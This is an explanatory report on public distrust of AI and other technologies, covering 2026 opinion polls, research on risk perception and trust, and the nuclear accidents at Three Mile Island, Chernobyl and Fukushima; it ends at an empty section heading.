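# Public Distrust of Technology and the Trade-off Between Near-Term Harms and Long-Term Scientific Benefits

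## Trust in science, technology and AI: the question and the current figures

Public distrust of technology is a widespread expectation that a technology, or the organisations behind it, will do harm or mislead people. Governments, buyers and people living nearby who expect harm can slow a technology down or stop it, and they are often right to. But a technology that visibly injures some people may also help many more, later and less visibly, and delaying it can then do more harm than the injuries that prompted the delay. This trade-off has long existed in nuclear power, medicine and farming, and it now arises with artificial intelligence (AI).

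Suppose a hospital brings in an AI tool to read cancer scans. The tool finds more tumours than the hospital's radiologists did, but in its first year it misses one that any of them would have caught. The patient dies, the local paper runs the story, and the hospital drops the tool. After that, some patients whom the tool would have saved go undiagnosed, and neither they nor their families ever learn that it would have saved them. Whether the hospital made a mistake depends on how much better the tool was and whether engineers could have fixed the fault while the tool kept running. It also depends on whether patients would have trusted the tool less, or forgiven the error more readily, if its makers had announced from the start which tumours it tends to miss.

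Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, institution or technology that one cannot check oneself. Almost nobody can check a program that reads medical scans, so a patient who accepts its result is trusting either the program or someone who vouches for it. Distrust is the expectation that one of them will do harm or mislead. Someone who has never thought about a technology neither trusts nor distrusts it. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, which for psychological reasons can be much higher or lower than the rate at which it actually injures people. Backlash is the laws, refusals, withdrawals and protests that slow a technology after distrust of it has grown.

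Distrust and backlash are easy to confuse, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* covers both. When a Florida real estate executive told a graduating class that AI was the next Industrial Revolution, the crowd booed, which expressed distrust but didn't slow anything down. Data centre cancellations, which reached a record in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from local communities, are an example of backlash.

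### Four objects of trust

When people say they do or don't trust "AI", they may mean the scientists who research it, the technology itself, the companies that sell it, or the regulators who are supposed to oversee it. In the hospital case, a patient might trust the researchers, doubt the program, distrust the vendor and have no view of the regulator. Survey questions often don't specify which of these they refer to, so respondents have to choose.

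Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that researchers also use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. Acceptance, for instance, is willingness to use AI, and a person may be willing to use it without viewing it favourably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times in the average paper, but only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

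Scientists are the most trusted of the four. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 68 countries and found that in most of those countries, most people trust scientists. This finding is about scientists in general, and it is weak evidence of trust in the researchers who build AI, since most of the best-known ones work for companies.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 how often they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21% answered most or almost all of the time, while 49% answered some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The poll also asked whom they would rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Just 3% chose the tool alone, 14% chose the human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% would turn down the more accurate reader, so accuracy is evidently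 not all that matters to them.

Most Americans express little trust in companies that use or develop AI, or in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses, a category that includes banks and supermarkets, "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about six in ten adults lacked confidence in U.S. companies developing and using AI. The most negative result comes from the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 74% had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

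Trust in regulators is not much higher. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Among Republicans the share fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so the answers are probably in large part a judgement on who is in office rather than on AI regulation. The wording of the question also matters. In a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center (2025), 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not.

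Public support for regulating AI is high despite low confidence in regulators. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may explain much of this support, since a public that trusts neither the companies nor the government would naturally want someone else to do the checking.

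### Five surveys of Americans

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Max Roser, 2026) gives the best single view of American opinion. Roser, who founded the data publication Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026 that used probability samples, meaning that the pollsters chose respondents at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Polls of volunteers can be misleading. In one, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did.

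| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Bentley University and Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% more harm, 52% equal amounts, 9% more good |
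| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in one's day-to-day life | 55% more harm, 34% more good, 11% no opinion |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | General view of AI | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | More negative than positive; 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

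All five polls found more negative than positive opinion, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Pew and Gallup do, and only 9% of respondents in each survey were positive. Quinnipiac reports no such option, and 34% of its respondents were positive. Among respondents who gave a positive or negative answer, the negative share was about 85% at Pew, 81% at Gallup and 62% at Quinnipiac.

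So the middle answer includes people from both camps, but apparently more from the favourable one. If the same public answered both Gallup's question and Quinnipiac's, the 52% in Gallup's middle would have to divide into 25 points for "more good", 16 for "more harm" and 11 for no opinion. This comparison is rough, since Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac about the respondent's own life, and people tend to be gloomier about society. Gottfried and colleagues found 40% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, against 31% expecting one on themselves. Even so, many Americans beyond the 9% who are mainly excited see some good in AI and favour it when pressed to choose.

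The trend is harder to read than the level. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give Pew's answers for each year since 2021:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

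In 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, and in 2026 by more than five to one. As Roser notes, Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the answer options were the same. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. The national figure has hardly changed since, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

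Other polls show different trends. In Gallup's polling, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the equivalent share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Most of the rise in pessimism therefore matches a fall in the share with no opinion rather than in the share of optimists. This comparison covers only totals, because the poll did not follow the same individuals. A single percentage for "distrust" does not show whether a technology is losing supporters or losing the undecided, which are different problems.

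Concern about AI differs only modestly by party. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Roser, and only around one in ten in each party were mainly excited. The gap is wider on some questions about danger. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov uses a volunteer panel, a kind of sample that Roser left out.

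### Hope for science, and a wish for a slower pace

General questions about AI cover everything from medical research models to chatbots and automated job interviews. People sound more hopeful when pollsters ask specifically about science. In CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, and most respondents feared that AI models might act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

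The September Quinnipiac University Poll found much the same with a more specific question. Respondents were offered four views of what AI companies in the U.S. should do, and 77% chose some kind of delay: 30% thought the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. Neither poll's headline result shows whether people would still want a delay if it meant that treatments or discoveries arrived later. Respondents who are hopeful about cures and also want a slower pace may have weighed one against the other, or may never have compared them.

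Hope about science also does not always extend to AI in one's own medical care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found 60% of Americans uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% comfortable. Most were open to AI for administrative work and wanted a human to review what it does. They were split on whether AI would improve patients' health. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, while 43% expected more good than harm. For education, the figures were 64% and 27%. Biały and colleagues see a similar pattern across the studies they reviewed, with greater support where people think AI adds to human capacity, as in medical diagnostics, and less where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. Because attitudes depend on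 how AI is used, a general statement that the public does or doesn't distrust it gives a company little help in making decisions.

### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most of the publics surveyed by Pew in a 37-country study published in September 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes the results as a mix of concern and excitement, with concern most widespread in high-income countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 37% across the countries were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. The American figure for concern was 15 points above the median. The gap was wider on jobs, with 71% of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with a median of 46%. Only South Korea and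 Australia had higher shares than the United States.

A second survey of 37 countries came out within a week, with nearly the opposite main result. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, whereas Pew found only one country, Israel, where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Gallup ran the second survey for Microsoft, which sells AI products, and interviewed about 1,000 people per country between April and July (*IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, Begeek, 2026).

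The survey's funding is a reason to read its questions closely, but it isn't needed to explain the difference. The two surveys cover different countries (Pew's list includes Australia and Gallup's first results do not). Pew also asks about the *increased* use of AI and has people weigh concern against excitement. Someone can have largely pleasant feelings about AI and still be more concerned than excited about its increased use. *Public Opinion*, a chapter from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows this kind of overlap. Worldwide, 59% of respondents in 2025 thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before, and 52% said that such products made them nervous. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have held both views.

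Survey results are also hard to compare across countries because awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question that is easy in one country may confuse people in another (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). In Pew's survey, a median of 25% were unsure how AI would affect jobs. Where many people have little experience with a technology, low reported concern may reflect a lack of opinion rather than trust.

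Still, using AI often does not seem to make people less worried about it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, although the world is generally optimistic. People in rich countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West," according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Begeek reports that even among Americans who use AI every day, 68% are worried.

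### Cause, strength and behaviour

None of these surveys can establish why opinion changed. Pew's jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the two are probably related. But people may have reacted to the product, to the news coverage, to warnings from researchers or to fears for their jobs, and a yearly percentage cannot separate these. Concern also doesn't always rise when expected. After widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. To isolate a cause, researchers need something like a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare the answers. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% used ordinary surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments.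 More than a quarter of the studies dealt with the United States.

Strength of feeling is nearly as hard to measure. Pew's question measures the balance between worry and enthusiasm, so it counts a person with one mild worry and no enthusiasm the same as a person who is deeply worried. Graded answers help somewhat. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited, and in the Ipsos survey far more people were at the negative extreme than at the positive one. That is decent evidence that the strong feelings are mostly negative, but it doesn't measure what anyone would give up for them. Respondents give up nothing that day by calling themselves very concerned or supporting a slower pace. The same March poll found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job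 obsolete.

The figures diverge most on behaviour, with use of AI rising as opinion soured. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" answer gained 11 points. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in early 2026, up from 34% a year earlier, and that young people, who use chatbots most, were also the most likely to expect harm from AI. People can use a technology they have doubts about. Many drive to work and would like fewer cars on the road, and an employee whose firm has adopted a chatbot may not have much choice. A poll showing distrust is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will stop using a product. Avoiding a product is not always a sign of distrust either. Among the half of American adults who do not use chatbots, the most common major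 reason, given by six in ten, was that they were not interested.

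## How a visible harm turns into distrust

Researchers have studied how people come to distrust a technology since the late 1960s, mostly using nuclear power as their example. They describe four steps. First, something goes wrong. People who hear about it then judge how dangerous the technology is. Next, news media, campaigners and officials pass the story on, which makes the consequences of the event larger or smaller. Finally, people judge whoever was supposed to prevent the harm. The order can vary, since someone who already distrusted the institution will let that distrust shape how they interpret the first report. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

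### Chosen, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated how much risk people accept by comparing the death rates of activities that were already part of their lives with the benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. If he was right, two patients facing the same chance of error from an AI diagnosis could react very differently if one had asked for it and the other's hospital had used it without telling her.

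Starr assumed that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk, but people put up with many dangers that they don't know about or can't afford to avoid. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly instead. Respondents rated 30 activities and technologies and thought the existing risks of most of them were too high. The gap between chosen and imposed risks was also much smaller than Starr had claimed.

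The respondents also rated each hazard on characteristics such as whether people could control it and how well science understood it. Many of these ratings were correlated, and in *Perception of Risk* (1987) Slovic reduced them to two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that people feel they cannot control, that could kill many people at once, or that endanger some people for the benefit of others. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. Dread predicted perceived risk better than unfamiliarity did, and people wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

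Nuclear power scored high on both factors. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of the 30 hazards. A group of experts, whose rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, put it twentieth.

### The affect heuristic

Dangerous technologies tend to be useful, because societies usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people rate whatever they consider risky as less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgements on one overall good or bad feeling about a thing. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychological term for such feelings.

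Their first experiment used time pressure. If consulting a feeling is quicker than analysis, people in a hurry should rely on feeling more, and their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had unlimited time, and the rest had 5.2 seconds per rating, with a countdown on the screen. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. A negative correlation means that students who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, and −1 is the lowest possible value. The correlation averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across items for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.33 against −0.45) and could have arisen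 by chance.

The second experiment is closer to what happens after an accident. The researchers had 219 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Depending on the group, the texts covered only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not cover its benefits. Individual students were much less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

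Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on the rating that the text did not mention:

| What the text described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
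| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

News of danger had the largest effect. People who read about a technology's hazards rated its usefulness about a point lower, although they had read nothing about its usefulness. So after a visible harm, people may see the technology as less beneficial as well as riskier, and both changes would weaken the argument for tolerating the harm.

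It is less certain that feelings are responsible. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings link the two ratings. People might reach the same answers by reasoning, or by taking "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The difference matters for correcting mistaken beliefs, because statistics about benefits should help someone who has reasoned badly more than someone who is relying on a feeling.

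### Named victims

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that many people will send small donations to pay for one girl's operation, but few will give anything to stop hospitals from deteriorating and causing slightly more deaths. Psychologists call this the identified-victim effect. One explanation is that people feel sympathy for someone with a name and a face but not for a number. Another is that a named victim has definitely suffered, while a statistical victim is a small added risk spread over thousands of people, none of whom can ever know that the policy killed them. Proportion may also matter, because one sick child is the whole group a reader is thinking about, while a hundred deaths among a million patients is a tiny fraction.

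The experimental evidence is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But a literature review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found an average effect close to zero, and when Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2007 experiment with about a thousand people, they found no effect. These experiments also measured gifts to charity, and trust in a technology may work differently.

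The imbalance after an accident isn't entirely psychological, though. In the hospital example, even the fairest editor could have named only the patient who died.

### How the story spreads

People's individual judgements are only the first effect of a visible harm. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern and substantial economic damage. It compares society to a chain of radio stations, each of which receives a signal and passes it on stronger or weaker.

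*The social amplification of risk* describes two stages at which public concern about a harm can grow. In the first, information passes through "stations", which include the scientist who explains the risk, the news media, cultural groups and networks of friends. Repetition, public disagreement between experts and dramatic pictures increase concern at this stage. In the second, residents protest, customers buy something else, regulators write rules and insurers raise their premiums. These responses have secondary effects, such as falling house prices near a plant or lower sales of similar products, and they can affect companies that had no part in the original event. The stations can also reduce concern. Road deaths are so common that most never make the national news, and people worry about driving less than its death toll would justify.

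How strongly people react to an event depends a lot on what they think it reveals, which Slovic called its signal value in 1987. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country, because it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the system and that something worse may follow. The missed tumour has high signal value for the same reason. Any of the hospital's radiologists would have caught it, so the tool evidently fails in ways doctors don't expect, and nobody knows how many other scans it has misread.

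An accident that kills nobody can cost an industry a great deal. Suppose a valve sticks at one of 60 power plants built to the same design. Nobody is injured, and the repair costs $5 million. If the regulator then closes all 60 plants for three weeks of inspections, and each plant loses $1 million a day, the industry loses $1.26 billion, or about 250 times the cost of the repair. New rules and cancelled orders would add to the loss. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths, led to stricter regulation of the whole American nuclear industry. Such inspections may well be worth their cost, for example if the same valve is about to stick at ten other plants.

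Some systematic evidence supports the framework. One study, also called *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 hazard events to examine how physical damage, media coverage and public perception contributed to social and economic costs. It concluded that amplification substantially affected the kind and size of those costs and varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk. Public reactions are therefore to some extent predictable. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) identifies low-level radiation as a hazard that reliably triggers them.

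Still, the framework is easier to illustrate than to test, because a large reaction counts as amplification and a small one as weakening, so almost any outcome fits. The word "amplification" also implies that the experts' estimate of the risk is correct and that any further concern is distortion, which needs separate evidence.

### The verdict on the institution

After an accident, people also judge the operator and the regulator. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that distrust is central to conflicts over risk and is much easier to create than to undo. According to this trust asymmetry hypothesis, bad news lowers trust more than equally important good news raises it.

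*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes the survey behind the argument. Participants imagined a nuclear power plant in their community and considered 45 invented news items about it, each as though it were the only one. Some items were good (the plant keeps careful records) and others were bad (its records are poor). *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. The bad items lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, and the good ones raised it by 3.07.

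Among the individual items, falsified records and employees drunk on the job damaged trust the most, with a cover-up not far behind. A serious accident that the staff brought under control did very little damage, about as much as a failure to give money to local charities. A local board with the authority to close the plant increased trust more than any other good item. Participants apparently cared less about whether something had gone wrong than about whether the managers were honest and whether anyone could stop them.

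Slovic explains this partly by the form news takes. An accident or a lie is a specific event that makes a story, while a safe year has no such event to report. Bad news also seems more believable. In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, people were more willing to trust a message saying a food colouring was harmful than one saying it was safe.

But many participants probably disliked nuclear power beforehand, so bad news may have had more effect because it agreed with what they already thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations with a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad news again had more effect than good. But respondents with clear views for or against interpreted events to suit those views, and bad news had more effect in its own right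 only among people in the middle.

Undecided people matter a great deal to public opinion about AI. The recent rise in pessimism in the Quinnipiac polls seems to have come mostly from Americans who previously had no opinion, as one would expect if bad news mainly sways the undecided.

*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared nuclear power with the drug industry, which participants viewed more favourably, and single events with policies that cover many events. For nuclear managers, a good policy raised trust about as much as a bad one lowered it (1.69 and 1.68 points, on a scale from −3 to +3), but a single good event raised trust by only 0.83 points, while a single bad one lowered it by 1.55. In the drug industry, good policies raised trust more than bad policies lowered it, although a single bad event still had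 more effect than a single good one. A lasting change in how a company operates should therefore win back more trust after an accident than a one-off good deed.

All these studies used invented news. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 provided a better test, because Richard Eiser and two colleagues happened to have surveyed people's attitudes to nuclear power shortly before it. They surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to any new one, but Eiser and White call the change modest, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. If trust broke at the first piece of bad news, it should have broken then. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), by George Cvetkovich and colleagues, supports this conclusion with two surveys in which people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food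 supply affected how they responded to news about it.

Trust also depends on the kind of mistake. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) described decisions in which managers treated a situation as dangerous or safe and turned out to be right or wrong. In the nuclear version of the experiment, people trusted managers who had treated the situation as dangerous more than those who had treated it as safe, and being right made no reliable difference overall. Trust even rose when managers openly admitted a false alarm. The study tested only single false alarms, and people may lose patience with repeated ones. But if the public rewards caution more than accuracy, a regulator has a reason to delay a technology even when the evidence favours it.

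A mistake can also reduce trust in people who did not make it. In a follow-up experiment, when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller degree, in doctors generally. Distrust of an institution probably also spreads to the tools it uses. Biały and colleagues note that people's trust in an AI diagnosis may come from their trust in the health care system, so a hospital that patients already distrust will find it harder to introduce even an accurate tool.

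### What death counts leave out

The usual defence of the public's risk ratings is that they measure something other than deaths. A skier killed on a mountain and a child poisoned by a factory count equally in a death toll, but most people see a difference. The skier agreed to the danger, enjoyed the benefit and could have stopped, while the child did none of these things and the factory's owners kept the profit. People also dread a risk more, and find it less acceptable, when it is imposed on them unfairly or without their consent or control, so the ratings may reflect moral judgements as much as errors about probability.

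In 1987 Slovic wrote that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts usually omit. In 1993 he attributed conflicts over risk to participatory democracy and to social and technological changes that destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans what risks and benefits they saw in AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes. Respondents named many of both and weighed them against each other in some detail. The researchers argue that a single risk rating can't show whether a person fears wrongful convictions, discrimination or a judgement without empathy. Consent is also a problem, because someone in a legal dispute has to respond to an opponent who uses AI, even if they would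 not have chosen to involve it. Under European rules, the companies that sell AI mostly assess its risks themselves, so a citizen who distrusts the assessment isn't necessarily mistaken.

The objection is largely right, but it doesn't explain all the experimental results. Someone can reasonably refuse a safe technology because others imposed it, but that has no bearing on how large its benefit is. When people read about the hazards of nuclear power and then conclude that it is less useful to society, they have changed their minds about its usefulness without any evidence on it. A government can respect the public's wish for consent and fairness and still correct the public's beliefs about how many people a treatment would save.

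### Studies of AI

Most studies of this process in AI ask people to rate possible uses, and few measure reactions to an actual accident. In one of the most detailed, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024; journal version 2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each respondent saw 15 statements drawn at random from 71, such as "AI raises living standards", and rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky and useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. On a scale from −100% to +100%, with zero as neutral, respondents on average considered the developments fairly likely (+12.7%), quite risky (+34.7%), roughly neutral in usefulness (−5.2%) and bad on the whole (−19.7%).

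Respondents considered misuse by criminals the greatest risk, followed by surveillance of private life and AI that determines warfare. They rated medical diagnosis the most useful and better health the most welcome. As in the experiments on the affect heuristic, statements that seemed riskier also seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.52). The correlation was stronger across respondents (−0.64), with those who saw more risk in AI generally seeing less benefit in it. People may also have relied on a single impression when they rated risks to themselves and to society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers left one out. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compared Germany with China, did the same.

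Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how good or bad people rated the statements overall. Benefit carried somewhat more weight than risk (0.67 against 0.49), and how likely people thought the statements were to come true had no significant relation to the overall rating. If these weights hold more widely, a company that only reassures people about safety addresses the smaller part of their objection, because many of them also doubt that the product is useful.

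These figures are consistent with the affect heuristic but don't establish it. Some of the statements describe things that are bad by definition, such as criminals' misuse of AI, which nobody expects to be useful. The 96.5% also describes averages of roughly 230 ratings per statement, which are far less noisy than one person's opinions. The pattern also had exceptions. Respondents considered AI art among the safest and most useless items, and they welcomed AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, which they considered low-risk.

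Age and gender explained only about 4% of the differences in perceived risk. Older Germans saw more risk in AI than younger ones, whereas in the United States concern is now higher among adults under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64. People who felt more capable with AI saw less risk in it. Familiarity may calm unfounded fears, but it may also make people complacent, and one study that Kieslich and colleagues cite did find that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks.

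There is less evidence on how stories about AI spread. An analysis of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024, cited in Brauner and colleagues) found that coverage of AI increased after the release of ChatGPT and became more negative, especially in regional papers. An earlier study of three decades of the New York Times found more positive coverage than negative. The tone changed at about the same time as American concern jumped, but newspapers may have been reflecting their readers' concern as much as causing it.

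In research summarised by Kieslich and colleagues, people who see more risk in AI are more hesitant to use it and more likely to want strict regulation. Regulation can delay a product for everyone, not just for those who are hesitant to use it.

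## Nuclear power: accidents, stricter rules and rising costs

Nuclear power is the longest-running example of a technology that slowed down after frightening accidents. Accidents alarmed the public, regulators wrote stricter rules, and plants took longer to build. Costs rose, utilities cancelled their orders, and coal and gas supplied the electricity instead. These things did not always happen in that order, although the usual account says they did. American reactors were getting more expensive, and utilities had almost stopped ordering them, before the first of the three famous accidents.

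### Three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) reports that scientists have not conclusively attributed any death to its radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, nevertheless required builders to document their safety practices in much more detail, and in the same period began stationing its own inspectors at construction sites. That is a large response to an accident with no confirmed radiation deaths, but the accident had high signal value, meaning that people took it as a warning of further or worse accidents.

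Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. In April 1986 explosions destroyed a reactor building, and the fire released radioactive material for about nine days. Kharecha and Hansen, citing a United Nations scientific committee, count 43 deaths by 2006 that were conclusively due to radiation: 28 plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 people with thyroid cancer. Projections of the eventual death toll run into the thousands, but nearly all of these deaths are statistical estimates, and the individual victims can't be identified.

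Deaths were only part of the damage from Chernobyl. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, report that the response and clean-up took more than 500,000 people, and that Belarus spent 22% of its 1991 national budget on the consequences. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and people in Slovic's survey said that kind of concealment would greatly reduce their trust.

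Governments responded to Chernobyl by promising to notify each other of accidents, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. In Sweden, areas that received more fallout voted more heavily for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988.

In March 2011, a tsunami led to a meltdown at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as related to radiation. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) reports an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Within 14 months of the meltdown, Japan had stopped all of its reactors. Two restarted and ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015.

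Germany, which had no accident of its own, closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and decided to close the rest by 2022. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already negotiated a phase-out around 2000, but Angela Merkel's government had postponed it into the 2030s shortly before the tsunami. After about 250,000 people protested, Merkel returned to something close to the old schedule. Fukushima therefore led Germany to restore a policy that three decades of opposition to nuclear power, much of it dating from Chernobyl, had already produced.

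### Why American reactors became expensive

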